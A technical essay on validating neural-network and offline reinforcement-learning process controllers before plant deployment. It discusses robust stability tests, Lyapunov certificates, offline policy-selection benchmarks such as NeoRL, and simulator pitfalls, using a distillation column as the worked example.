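Computing r̃ requires running the controller backwards, which most neural-network controllers don't directly allow. Many have no set point among their inputs because the target was built into the reward during training. Others have a set point but can't be inverted. If a network never opens the valve beyond 60%, it may output 60% for every high set point, so a recorded position of 60% matches many fictitious references and 65% matches none. A network with internal memory also needs a starting state, which a log made under another controller doesn't contain.

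There is a way round the inversion. The engineer can feed the recorded measurements to the network and treat the gap between the recorded valve position and the network's output as a disturbance:

v = u − K(y).

If v is the recorded valve position minus the position the network would have chosen, the log shows what would have happened with the network in charge and a disturbance of v added to the valve at every reading. The specification must limit how far the temperature may stray for a given size of v. This test works for any deterministic network whose inputs are in the log. It is least informative where the network differs most from the operators. If the network would hold the valve 5 points lower all day, v is a constant push of 5 points, unlike any disturbance the column will experience in service.

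### Testing every plant that fits the data

The second approach uses the data to fit a model of the plant and then allows for the model's errors. Suppose the bottom temperature follows

next y = a × y + b × u.

With a proportional controller and the set point at zero, the deviation at each reading is a − bk times the deviation at the previous one. The loop is stable if a − bk lies between −1 and 1.

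Suppose the best estimates are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. A gain of 3.5 gives a multiplier of −0.85, which is stable, although the temperature swings above and below its target. But if the data also fit a = 0.85 and b = 0.6, the multiplier could be −1.25 and the swings would grow, so the engineer rejects this gain. If a longer experiment narrows the ranges to 0.88–0.92 for a and 0.47–0.53 for b, the worst-case multiplier is −0.975 and the same gain just passes.

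Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002), in *Model validation for control and controller validation*, turn this into an exact test for linear controllers. They fit a model with parameters θ̂ and compute the covariance matrix P of the estimates. The set of plausible plants is the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) < χ,

where χ is 5.99 for two parameters at the 95% level. One calculation at each frequency then determines whether the candidate stabilises every plant in the set, and another finds its worst performance. Since the set contains the real plant with 95% probability, a controller that stabilises the whole set stabilises the real plant with at least that probability.

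The size of the set depends on the experiment. At each frequency, the variance of the estimated response is roughly

(number of parameters / number of samples) × (noise power / input power).

Doubling the size of the valve movements quadruples the input power, so it narrows the set as much as recording for four times as long. If the valve hardly moves, the set is so large that few controllers pass, whereas almost every controller would survive falsification on the same log. For an acceptance test, rejecting too many controllers is safer than accepting too many.

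In the second part of their paper, Gevers and colleagues apply the test to a simulated ferrosilicon furnace. The controller adjusts the iron oxide in the raw materials once a day to keep the silicon content near 76%. They simulated 300 days twice, once in open loop with random changes in iron oxide, and once in closed loop with an existing controller running and random changes to its set point. The candidate controller stabilised every plant in the sets obtained from the two simulations. It kept the amplification of any disturbance within the required limit of 1 decibel, or about 12%, for every plant in the closed-loop set but not for every plant in the open-loop set.

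The verdict on the same controller and furnace therefore depended on how the researchers collected the data. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there was only one simulated record of each kind. Even after most of a year of deliberate variation, the estimated effect of iron oxide was more than twice its true value in both runs, although both sets included the truth.

### Why good controllers fail it

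A candidate is rejected if it fails on any plant in the set, even if it would work on the real plant. In another simulation, of a flexible mechanical transmission, the limit on amplification was 6 dB. The worst case was 5.00 dB in the closed-loop set and 5.97 dB in the open-loop set, so a slightly noisier experiment could have led to the rejection of a controller that met the limit on the true system.

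Simpler tests are even stricter. One compares the controller's stability margin with the largest distance between the design model and any plant in the set. For the furnace's open-loop set, the margin (0.0169) was smaller than the distance (0.0225), so this test could not clear the candidate, although the exact test showed that the controller stabilised every plant. Brozenec and colleagues cite this conservatism as a reason to test controllers directly on the data.

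The exact test also assumes that the plant is linear, that it doesn't change and that the chosen model structure can represent it fully. Gevers and colleagues extend the method to simpler models, but their main stability result covers only one input and one output. A distillation column has two valves that each affect both temperatures, and its condenser fouls. (Feedback in the data can also bias the model, a problem that simulators share.)

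A neural network is harder to test because it isn't linear. Engineers can replace it with a linear approximation near the normal operating point, but the result then holds only for small deviations from that point. They can also draw plants at random from the set and simulate the network on each, which estimates how often it fails but doesn't prove that it never does.

### Proofs for neural-network controllers

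The usual way to prove that a nonlinear loop is stable is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that behaves like stored energy. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls whenever the process is away from the target. In the column's best-estimate model, a gain of 1 multiplies the deviation y by 0.4 at each reading, so V = y² falls to 16% of its previous value. A gain of 5 multiplies y by −1.6, so V grows by a factor of 2.56 at each reading.

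For a neural-network controller, V is often a second neural network trained on sampled conditions. A verification program then searches the whole region for a point where V does not decrease. Any such point goes into the training data, and training and search repeat until the program proves that none remains. The proof is necessary because even a million samples can miss a point where V fails.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes the search easier by using a V made of flat pieces. The program lists the pieces and checks that V is positive at their corners. It then uses the plant's exact equations to check that V decreases within each piece. Training and proof took 11 seconds for an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a controller of two six-neuron layers. They took 3,194 seconds for a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four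 64-neuron layers. None of three rival tools produced a usable certificate for the arm. The arm's proof covers joint angles within 22.5° of the target. The program also handled an epidemic model with ten state variables in 77 seconds, but that model had no controller.

These are small systems by the standards of a process plant. A physical model that tracks the composition on each tray of a 40-tray column has 40 state variables before it includes temperatures or liquid levels. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking this kind of V is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The number of variables isn't the only obstacle, since the arm took about 40 times as long as the ten-variable epidemic model.

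The proofs also assume that the equations are exactly right and contain no noise. Plant engineers could fit a small model to their log and verify the controller on that model. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) takes a similar approach for a small drone, using a neural network trained to approximate the drone's movement as the equations of motion. Any proof would then apply only to the fitted model, and the engineers must show separately how far the real plant can depart from it.

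Some researchers make certification part of the design. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller and its Lyapunov function V together for systems with known equations, but still describes certifying the pair as challenging. An owner who has bought a finished controller would have to retrain it to use this approach.

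### Certificates from data

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) assume that the engineer knows which terms could appear in the system's equations, such as a temperature, a flow or their product, but not the coefficients. They get the coefficients from data, then train and verify a controller and a function V, each with 80 neurons. They succeeded on two simulated systems with three state variables, using 300 noise-free samples for one and 50 for the other.

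For noisy data, the proof must hold for every set of coefficients that fits the data, which applies the idea of Gevers and colleagues to a neural network. The engineer has to supply a bound on the total error in the measured rates of change, which is demanding in a plant. If a thermometer is accurate to 0.1 °C and the log has one reading a minute, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 °C, ten times the column's drift of 0.02 °C a minute in the earlier example. Averaging over longer periods reduces the error but hides fast movements. The samples in both simulations also came from randomly chosen states and control settings, whereas a plant's log mostly contains the same few states and settings repeated.

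Noise can make it impossible to guarantee stability, even for a linear system. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Data-driven Model Reference Control* (2023) used 100-sample records from a simulated aircraft with unstable pitch. As the noise increased, the chance of finding a controller with guaranteed stability fell, and the method hardly ever succeeded at more than twice the reference noise level.

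A network that copies an existing controller may keep that controller's guarantee. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) considers a predictive controller designed to tolerate a certain amount of error in its own commands. If the network's commands stay within that tolerance, the loop almost surely remains stable and within its constraints. This suits a plant that already runs such a controller and whose operators want a faster version. But as with any imitator, a good score on the old controller's log doesn't show that the network's commands will stay within the tolerance.

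When a supplier won't disclose how a controller works, *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2025) uses neural networks to search for a stability certificate based on recorded behaviour. The certificate is for *input-to-state stability*, which means that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations. A certificate fitted to recorded points still needs a proof that it holds between those points, which requires some knowledge of how the plant behaves there. If the certificate covers only part of the operating range, something such as a run-time safety filter must keep the process within that part.

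### Proving that a controller fails

Formal methods can also prove that a controller has a fault. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) examines controllers with high average returns on two standard simulated tasks, holding a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The researchers searched for starting conditions from which the returns stayed very poor, then used arithmetic that tracks every rounding error to prove that the trajectories from those conditions exist.

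Some of the bad trajectories repeat forever, so the controller never reaches its target. An average over randomly chosen starting conditions can miss them. The researchers also distilled the networks into short formulas, which engineers often prefer because they can read them. The formulas had considerably more of these persistent failures than the networks did, so readable controllers need the same search for bad starting conditions.

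## Experiments on whether offline evaluation picks good controllers

Each learning algorithm and choice of settings produces a different controller, so an owner may have dozens of candidates but be able to try only one or two on the plant. The owner has to use the log to choose which to try, and never learns whether that choice was right because the rejected controllers aren't run. In a simulation, researchers can run every candidate and check whether the offline evaluation was correct.

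Offline evaluation is easier in simulation than on a plant. Simulated valves don't stick and simulated thermometers don't drift unless someone programs them to. The designers also know the reward exactly, because they wrote it, whereas a plant may have one laboratory result a day and no agreed price for off-specification product. A method that fails in simulation is unlikely to do better on a plant, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

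### Rank correlation and regret

Suppose two estimators each predict the yield of four candidate controllers for the column.

| Candidate | True yield | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| B | 92% | 95% | 89% |
| C | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| D | 88% | 89% | 93% |

*Rank correlation* measures how well the estimated order matches the true one. For n candidates it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

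where d is the difference between a candidate's true and estimated ranks. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random orders average 0. Estimator 1 swaps A and B, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Estimator 2 swaps B and D, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is only 0.2.

*Regret* is the true performance of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Estimator 1 picks B, so its regret is 2 points of yield. Estimator 2 picks A, so its regret is zero even though it orders the candidates poorly. Regret is closer to what the owner cares about, but a single lucky pick can make it zero, so researchers average it over many tasks.

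Neither measure includes the incumbent. If the operators average 93%, then estimator 1's choice is worse than leaving them in charge.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends regret to cases where the owner can run and retrain the candidates for a limited time. The extended measure compares the final choice with the best controller the owner could have obtained from any candidate in that time.

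### NeoRL: conservative logs and a realistic baseline

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built *NeoRL*, a set of simulated tasks meant to resemble industrial practice. The first version has 51 tasks: 27 with walking or running robots, nine with a simulated industrial process, nine with energy storage in buildings and six with share trading.

For each simulator, the researchers trained a controller by trial and error and saved versions of it along the way. Versions that reached about 25%, 50% and 75% of the best return served as incumbents. At each level, the researchers used three similar versions to produce the training log and a fourth to produce a separate test log a tenth of the size. The training logs contained 99, 999 or 9,999 runs. In every simulator except the industrial process, the researchers added noise to a fifth of the actions to imitate human variation.

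That noise makes the logged performance a poor baseline. On one hopping-robot task, the log's average return was 1,551, but the same incumbent scored 2,294 without the added noise. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains its value estimates to be low for actions missing from the log, scored 2,207, so it beat the log but not the controller that a real system would have in service. Qin and colleagues therefore compare each algorithm with the noise-free incumbent, which they call the deterministic policy.

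By that standard, six learning algorithms beat the working controller in 158 of 306 comparisons. CQL did so on 45 of the 51 tasks, and the other five did so on between 12 and 33. The six algorithms failed to outperform plain imitation of the log in 153 comparisons. These counts overstate how well the algorithms would do in practice, because the researchers chose each one's settings by running the resulting controllers on the true simulator, which a plant owner can't do.

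### What happened when the log made the choice

The researchers then used fitted Q evaluation (FQE) to choose controllers based on the log. They tested it on nine tasks with a two-legged walking robot, and each task had hundreds of candidate controllers. For each task, they scaled true performance so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best scored 1.

| Average over nine tasks | Result |
|---|---|
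| Rank correlation | −0.005 |
| Score of FQE's first choice | 0.09 |
| Average score of its top five | 0.14 |
| Score of the best among its top five | 0.33 |
| Expected score of a random pick | 0.43 |

On this scale the regret was 0.91 with FQE and 0.57 with a random pick. Even trying FQE's top five controllers on the plant and keeping the best would have done worse, on average, than picking one controller at random. In six of the nine tasks, FQE's first choice scored below 0.04, almost the worst of the available controllers. One likely reason is that FQE's extrapolations were too optimistic for controllers that moved far from the logged conditions.

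This experiment tested one estimator on one kind of robot, and the pools contained many very poor controllers. In the published version of *NeoRL* (2022), Qin, Zhang and colleagues tested offline selection on all 52 tasks of an enlarged set. They added weighted importance sampling, the variant that divides by the sum of the weights, and considered only the final controller from each training run. The table gives average ranks among ten contenders, where 1 is best.

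| Contender | Settings chosen by true performance | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working controller | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Imitation | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |

The working controller is the same in all three columns, and its rank improves because offline selection made its rivals worse. CQL is clearly ahead with perfect selection but loses that advantage when selection relies on the log. Differences below about 1.9 ranks could be due to chance, so CQL isn't clearly worse than the working controller either. The ranks measure how much offline selection lost compared with perfect knowledge, but not whether it beat a random pick.

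Both estimators sometimes gave high values to controllers that performed terribly. Qin and colleagues suggest that future methods should predict the order of the candidates directly, since selection doesn't need accurate values. An acceptance test would also have to place the incumbent in that order.

They also found that a longer log of the same cautious behaviour adds little. Increasing the log from 100 to 1,000 runs improved five of seven algorithms, but only three improved further with 10,000 runs. Ten years of logs from steady operation may therefore be little more useful than one year.

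### NeoRL-2 and the work of 2026

Most of the same team built harder tasks after several years of applying these methods in industry. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) simulates seven systems with features that the first benchmark lacked, such as delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety limits. All the incumbents are deterministic, and one is a PID controller. Most training logs have about 100,000 steps, but the one for a nuclear fusion device has only 2,000 because real experiments on such devices are expensive.

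The researchers tried nine algorithms, including imitation learning. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 100 matches a controller trained directly on the simulator.

| Task | Incumbent's log | Imitation | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline with a long delay | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | −26.3 |
| Two masses on springs, PID incumbent | 56.6 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
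| Fusion device | 48.8 | 55.2 | 59.6 | −11.6 |
| Running robot with safety limits | 73.6 | 70.2 | 71.2 | −422.4 |

None of the nine algorithms improved on the log by 5 points in more than three of the seven tasks. All of them beat the PID controller, but imitation alone gained more than 8 points on that task, so part of the improvement didn't come from identifying better actions. The running robot is the most worrying case for a plant. Its log contains only safe behaviour, and crossing a limit ends the run with a large penalty. No algorithm matched the incumbent on this task, and one did disastrously. A well-run column's log also lacks examples of unsafe behaviour, because the operators never let the column flood.

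Gao and colleagues again picked each algorithm's best settings on the true simulator. They left out offline evaluation because they considered no method stable and consistent enough. *NeoRL-2* is a better test of learning from industrial logs than its predecessor, but it doesn't test whether anyone could identify the good controllers without a simulator.

Learning algorithms have continued to improve. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) presents an algorithm that scores highest on four of the seven *NeoRL-2* tasks and in total. But some newer work omits the industrial tasks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), like earlier studies, uses only the three robots from the first *NeoRL*.

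### Which estimator to trust

Tests designed for the estimators themselves are more informative about selection. Voloshin, Le and colleagues released an early one, the Caltech benchmarking suite, in 2019 and found that no estimator was best everywhere. Importance sampling worked well mainly when runs were short and the two policies were similar, as expected, because its weights multiply at each step.

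FQE also has settings, such as the size of its neural network and the length of training, that can change its estimates greatly. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why the obvious choice, the version that best predicts held-out records one step ahead, can be wrong when the process is random.

Suppose a batch turns out good (worth 10) or bad (worth 0) with equal probability, one step after the controller acts. With γ = 0.9, the correct value before the outcome is known is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The first-step target is either 9 or 0, so this value is always off by 4.5, a squared error of 20.25. There is no error at the second step. Now suppose a second value function wrongly values good batches at 8 and bad ones at 2. Its first-step targets are 7.2 and 1.8, so its starting value of 4.5 is off by 2.7, a squared error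 of 7.29. At the second step it is off by 2, which adds 4. Its total of 11.29 is lower than the correct function's 20.25 because it understates the differences that chance produces between batches.

Their alternative multiplies each one-step error by the difference between two versions' predictions and averages the results over the held-out records. If a version is correct, its one-step errors are due only to chance, so this average should be close to zero whichever other version it is compared with. The method picks the version whose worst average is smallest, after correcting for the size of the difference.

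On a hopping robot, this reduced the average error in the estimated return from 6.75 to 1.78. With logs that covered the relevant conditions poorly, it reduced the error from 12.02 to 5.26, only slightly below the naive method's 6.75 with good logs. When the researchers built logs in which about one run in ten followed the policy under evaluation, importance weighting reduced the error further.

The results were much weaker on DeepOPE, a collection of simulated robot tasks with 220 combinations of log and policy. The new method and its closest rival had average errors of 0.59 to 0.60 of the range between the worst and best policies, compared with 0.73 for the naive choice. Someone who knew that range and always guessed its midpoint would never be wrong by more than 0.5. An error shared by all the estimates would not change their ranking, but an owner who compared such an estimate with the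 incumbent's measured average could easily reach the wrong verdict.

The reliability of offline evaluation also depends on the goal. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) reports that, in a small teaching example, one method's rank correlation was 0.98 when the gowas a sum of rewards, but 0.13 when the policy also had to satisfy a constraint. A better model of the conditions each policy would visit raised the correlation with the constraint to 0.76, and a further change to the method raised it to 0.96. Acceptance criteria for a plant nearly always include constraints, so a good correlation for reward alone isn't enough.

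### The Industrial Benchmark

The industrial process in *NeoRL* is the Industrial Benchmark, which Siemens engineers designed to have the difficult features of turbines and chemical reactors without copying any particular machine. The controller adjusts three settings (velocity, gain and shift) while an outside load varies. It has to keep both energy consumption and wear low, but settings that reduce one tend to increase the other. Some effects appear only after a delay, and the amount of noise changes with the operating conditions, so one set of readings doesn't reveal the state of the process.

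Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested nine algorithms on 16 logs from this benchmark. The input was a history of readings totalling 180 numbers. One log was fully random, and the rest came from three incumbent controllers, with 0 to 80% of each controller's actions replaced by random ones. The bad controller moved all three settings to 100, where rewards are extremely poor, the mediocre one moved them to 25, and the third was already close to optimal.

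They report the tenth percentile of performance over the last part of training, not the average. Their reason is that a plant cannot reliably pick the best moment to stop training, so the owner may get one of the worse versions. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Algorithm | Bad, no random actions | Bad, 80% random | Mediocre, none | Mediocre, 60% | Near-optimal, none | Near-optimal, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
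| WSBC | −134 | −70 | −71 | −243 | −60 | −62 |
| MOOSE | −311 | −71 | −83 | −71 | −60 | −63 |
| TD3+BC | −326 | −113 | −80 | −74 | −60 | −64 |
| CQL | −292 | −272 | −89 | −80 | −61 | −61 |
| MOPO | −124 | −119 | −102 | −86 | −126 | −90 |

WSBC and MOOSE both fit a model of the process and improve the controller by running it on that model. One or the other had the best score on 13 of the 16 logs. But WSBC scored −243 on one log, even though it scored −69 on the log with slightly fewer random actions and −63 on the log with slightly more. An owner who had only the log that produced the −243 would have had no warning that the controller would do so badly.

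CQL, the strongest algorithm in *NeoRL*, did poorly on every log from the bad incumbent. Another algorithm, BCQ, restricts itself to actions that resemble the logged ones. It did worse than the working controller on all nine Industrial Benchmark tasks in *NeoRL* but came close to the best score on most of the Siemens logs from the near-optimal incumbent. An algorithm's reputation is therefore weak evidence about the controller it will produce from a particular log.

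MOReL, a ninth algorithm, failed on every log with random actions. Its detector is meant to stop the model from simulating unfamiliar conditions, but simulated runs often continued for hundreds of steps. The resulting controllers pushed the settings to the edge of their range, where there was usually no data.

### How far a controller may depart from the incumbent

Most of these algorithms let the user limit how far the new controller may depart from the incumbent. MOOSE and TD3+BC penalise actions that differ from the incumbent's. WSBC first trains a network to imitate the incumbent and then limits how far the network's weights may move from there.

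How far a learned controller should be allowed to depart from the incumbent depends on how good the incumbent is. The three algorithms that limit this departure all scored about −60 on the near-optimal incumbent's log without random actions, while MOPO, which has no such limit, scored −126. MOPO did best on the equivalent log from the bad incumbent. WSBC also did better than that incumbent, but the two algorithms that penalised actions different from the incumbent's stayed close to its very poor performance. An owner who doesn't know how good the operators are can't tell which case applies.

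*NeoRL* makes a more direct comparison. Qin and colleagues trained controllers on a fitted model of each process, with and without a penalty for departing from an imitation of the working controller. The table counts the tasks on which each version beat the working controller.

| Tasks | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots (27) | 18 | 2 |
| Industrial Benchmark (9) | 6 | 7 |
| Building energy (9) | 4 | 0 |
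| Share trading (6) | 5 | 6 |

Without the penalty, controllers for the robots and the buildings mostly exploited errors in the fitted model. On the Industrial Benchmark, the penalty barely changed the count. That result doesn't justify removing the penalty on a plant, because nobody can tell from the log in advance which kind of process produced it.

### HOFLON on a reactor and a paper machine

Start-ups and product changes suit learning from logs, since plants repeat them and each attempt has a clear beginning and end. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, developed a controller for such transitions and tested it on two simulated processes. They trained one model to predict the total future reward Q of an action and another to measure how unfamiliar a combination of situation and action is. At each step, the controller searches for the action a that maximises

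Q − λ₁ × (unfamiliarity) − λ₂ × (change from the previous action)².

The first penalty addresses a problem that Chan and colleagues found on a similar reactor, where choosing the highest predicted return led to thermal runaway. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, and a decision was needed every half hour.

The first test was the start-up of a polymerisation reactor, which must reach a target polymer concentration without overheating. The log contained 100 start-ups under simple automatic control. The researchers then ran HOFLON 100 times, along with implicit Q-learning, an established method that learns only from logged actions and imitates the better ones more strongly.

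| Reactor start-up | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers | 10,135 | 1,561 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 | 86 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 |

HOFLON's average was higher than the best start-up in the log. This comparison is more informative than the 29% gain over the log's average, because the researchers deliberately weakened the controller that produced the log, multiplying its standard gains by random factors between 0.3 and 1 for each run. A well-tuned controller would perform better and produce a less varied log. The test start-ups had the same range of starting conditions and the same sensor noise as the logged ones, so they don't show how HOFLON would handle a fouled reactor or a failed thermometer.

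In the second test, a paper machine changed from a light grade to a heavy one, with the basis weight rising from 64 to 102 grams per square metre, the ash content rising from 7 to 17%, and moisture held at 9%. HOFLON again earned a higher total reward than the logged controllers and implicit Q-learning. It followed the ash and moisture targets more closely but the basis weight target slightly less closely. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the weights they chose and argue that many mills would accept the trade-off. A mill that requires a new controller to match the old one on every measure would have to reject HOFLON.

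## Simulators as test plants

The simulated processes in the benchmarks don't represent any particular plant, so a good result on one doesn't show how a controller would run the column. Engineers need a simulator of the column itself to test that. A candidate can run through a year of weather on it in a few hours. The results are useful only if the simulator responds correctly to valve movements that the operators never made, and checks against the log can miss errors in those responses.

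### Physics, data or both

A physical simulator consists of mass and energy balances that a computer solves over time. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, use the example of a heat exchanger in which a hot liquid warms a cold one. The cold liquid's outlet temperature T changes at the rate

(v/V) × (T_in − T) + βU × (T_hot − T).

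The first term is the effect of cold liquid flowing through a volume V at rate v. The second is the heat crossing the wall, where β depends on the wall's area and the liquid's properties. Engineers know all of these quantities except the heat transfer coefficient U, which falls as deposits build up.

Simulating a column takes many equations, but some plants already have a simulator for training operators. The soft sensor in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* used one for a methanol column at Mitsui Chemicals and adjusted the simulator's feed purity and heat losses every five minutes. On a day of plant data held out from training, the error in feed purity was generally below 2% once the column had been running for a while.

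A simulator can match the plant data well even if some of its adjusted values are wrong. According to the study, an offset in the reboiler's steam meter and a change in heat loss can produce the same heat balance, so the data fit either explanation. The two explanations would predict different results if a candidate controller ran the column hotter, because heat loss rises with temperature and a meter offset doesn't.

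A data-driven simulator replaces the equations with a fitted model. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi et al., 2026) trains a neural network to predict eight quantities on a hydraulic test bench, including forces, pressures and piston position, from their present values and the valve current. Fitting a model takes much less engineering than deriving equations, but nothing keeps its predictions physically plausible in conditions far from the training data.

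Hybrid simulators keep the equations that engineers trust and fit the rest. Anantharaman and colleagues keep the energy balances and use a neural network to estimate only U. Engineers often use the term "digital twin" for a simulator that they keep matched to live data. Full-scale twins are still rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found only one study with a full-scale twin of a district heating and cooling network.

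### Running the candidate

The simplest test replays recorded disturbances. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) studies a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The published data for the network, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, cover 16 months of heat demand, electricity demand, prices and outdoor temperatures at one-minute intervals. A simulator can replay these because the controller doesn't affect them, but not the recorded storage temperatures, which depend on what the controller does.

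Engineers can estimate unmeasured disturbances as the gap between each logged measurement and the simulator's prediction, then apply the same gaps when they simulate the candidate controller. If the simulator predicts a temperature deviation of 0.16 °C and the log shows 0.25 °C, they add 0.09 °C at that step. The gaps also include the simulator's own errors, which might have been different under the candidate.

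The incumbent should run on the same simulator as the candidate, from the same starting state and with the same disturbances, so that good and bad days affect both controllers alike. Suppose daily yield has a standard deviation of 2 points under each controller, and the correlation between the paired runs is 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.63 points, so about ten simulated days on each controller give the precision that took 198 days on each in the earlier plant trial. Simulating more days makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the simulator's bias. If the simulator overstates the candidate's advantage by one point, that error remains however long the run.

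Engineers can copy a PID loop or a set of rules into the simulator if they know the settings. Human operators are harder to copy because someone has to fit a model of their habits. Engineers can then run that model on the simulator and compare the result with the plant's measured baseline. This tests the operator model and the simulator together, so a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong.

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the candidate runs on the plant's actual control system, but the input and output signals go to a computer running the simulator in real time. This exposes faults that a test entirely in software can miss, such as wrong units, late signals and a failed hand-back to the old controller. Delay alone can be decisive. In the earlier model of the column's bottom temperature, next y = 0.9 × y + 0.5 × u, a proportional controller with a gain of 2 leaves only a tenth of any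 deviation at the next reading. If each measurement arrives one reading late, the equation becomes

next y = 0.9 × y − 1.0 × (previous y),

and the temperature swings never die out.

In the Darmstadt network, the learned controller overrides only the top level of control, and the plant's control system restores the old rules if the buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range. This fallback is worth testing in simulation, where engineers can safely push the tank's temperature out of range. *Framework for the development and sim2real transfer of control strategies* describes software with standard interfaces for moving controllers from a simulation to the same network, which should reduce errors in the transfer.

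Differences in signal processing can also matter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a simulation of a live experiment, the controller moved the actuators in similar directions as in the experiment, but by very different amounts. The researchers attribute this mainly to the plasma rotation measurements, which came from different sources in the two cases.

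### Small errors over long runs

Engineers often validate a simulator by predicting one step ahead from each recorded situation. In a closed-loop test, however, the simulator has to start each step from its own previous prediction, errors included. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound. If the error in one step is at most ε, and the simulator multiplies any difference in its starting state by at most L, then the error after K steps is at most

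ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

For a one-step error of 1% of the measurement's range, the bound depends heavily on L.

| Behaviour of the process | L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences fade, as in a column that settles | 0.9 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Differences persist, as with the level in a tank | 1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Differences grow, as in a runaway reaction | 1.05 | 1% | 12.6% | 2,610% |

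The tank's prediction error reaches the bound if the simulator overestimates the inflow by 1% of the tank's volume at every step. After 100 steps, it predicts a full tank when the real one is empty. Random, independent errors would partly cancel, typically adding up to about 10%. The figure of 2,610% means only that the prediction has become useless, since the measurement can't leave its range by that much.

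A low one-step error may also be easy to achieve, because the column's top temperature changes so slowly that a model predicting no change would score well.

One remedy is to train the simulator on longer runs. Maitan and colleagues found that their network was inaccurate when they trained it on single steps, but much more accurate when they fed its predictions back for 70 steps and penalised the accumulated error. According to *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), training a model to predict the distant future directly also avoids some of the accumulation. But a closed-loop test still needs the readings in between, because the candidate controller uses each one to choose its next action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

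Validation should include free runs, in which the simulator receives the starting state and the recorded valve positions and disturbances, then runs without correction for as long as the planned test. Engineers should use records that they did not use for fitting, including start-ups and upsets, and compare the simulator's output with those records for every quantity in the acceptance criteria. This test can still favour the wrong simulator if the recorded valve positions came from a controller that was reacting to the process.

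### Two plants that fit the same log

Under feedback, the controller chooses each action in response to the measurements, so the log may not show the effect of the action alone. Control engineers call this the closed-loop identification problem. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) gives a linear example that also applies to the column.

Suppose the incumbent has a gain of 1 and a fixed set point, so u = −y at every reading. Two possible plants are

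Plant A: next y = 0.9 × y + 0.5 × u
Plant B: next y = 0.5 × y + 0.1 × u

| Temperature deviation y (°C) | Valve u (points) | Next y, plant A | Next y, plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With u = −y, both equations reduce to next y = 0.4 × y. Adding the same number to the coefficients of y and u doesn't change this, so infinitely many plants fit the log equally well. Neither a longer log nor random disturbances would distinguish them, because their one-step predictions are identical at every reading.

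The two plants behave differently as soon as the controller changes. With a gain of 4, plant B leaves 10% of any deviation at the next reading, which looks excellent. On plant A, the same gain multiplies each deviation by −1.1, so the temperature swings grow. An owner whose simulator was plant B and whose column was plant A would approve an unstable controller.

Free runs on this log are worse still, because they favour the wrong simulator. Suppose the real column is plant A and random disturbances with standard deviation s push the temperature at each reading. Simulator A's free-run error settles at about 2.3s, because it carries over 90% of its past error at each reading. Simulator B carries over only 50%, so its error is about 1.2s. The model next y = −0.4 × u scores best of all, even though it predicts that opening the steam valve cools the column.

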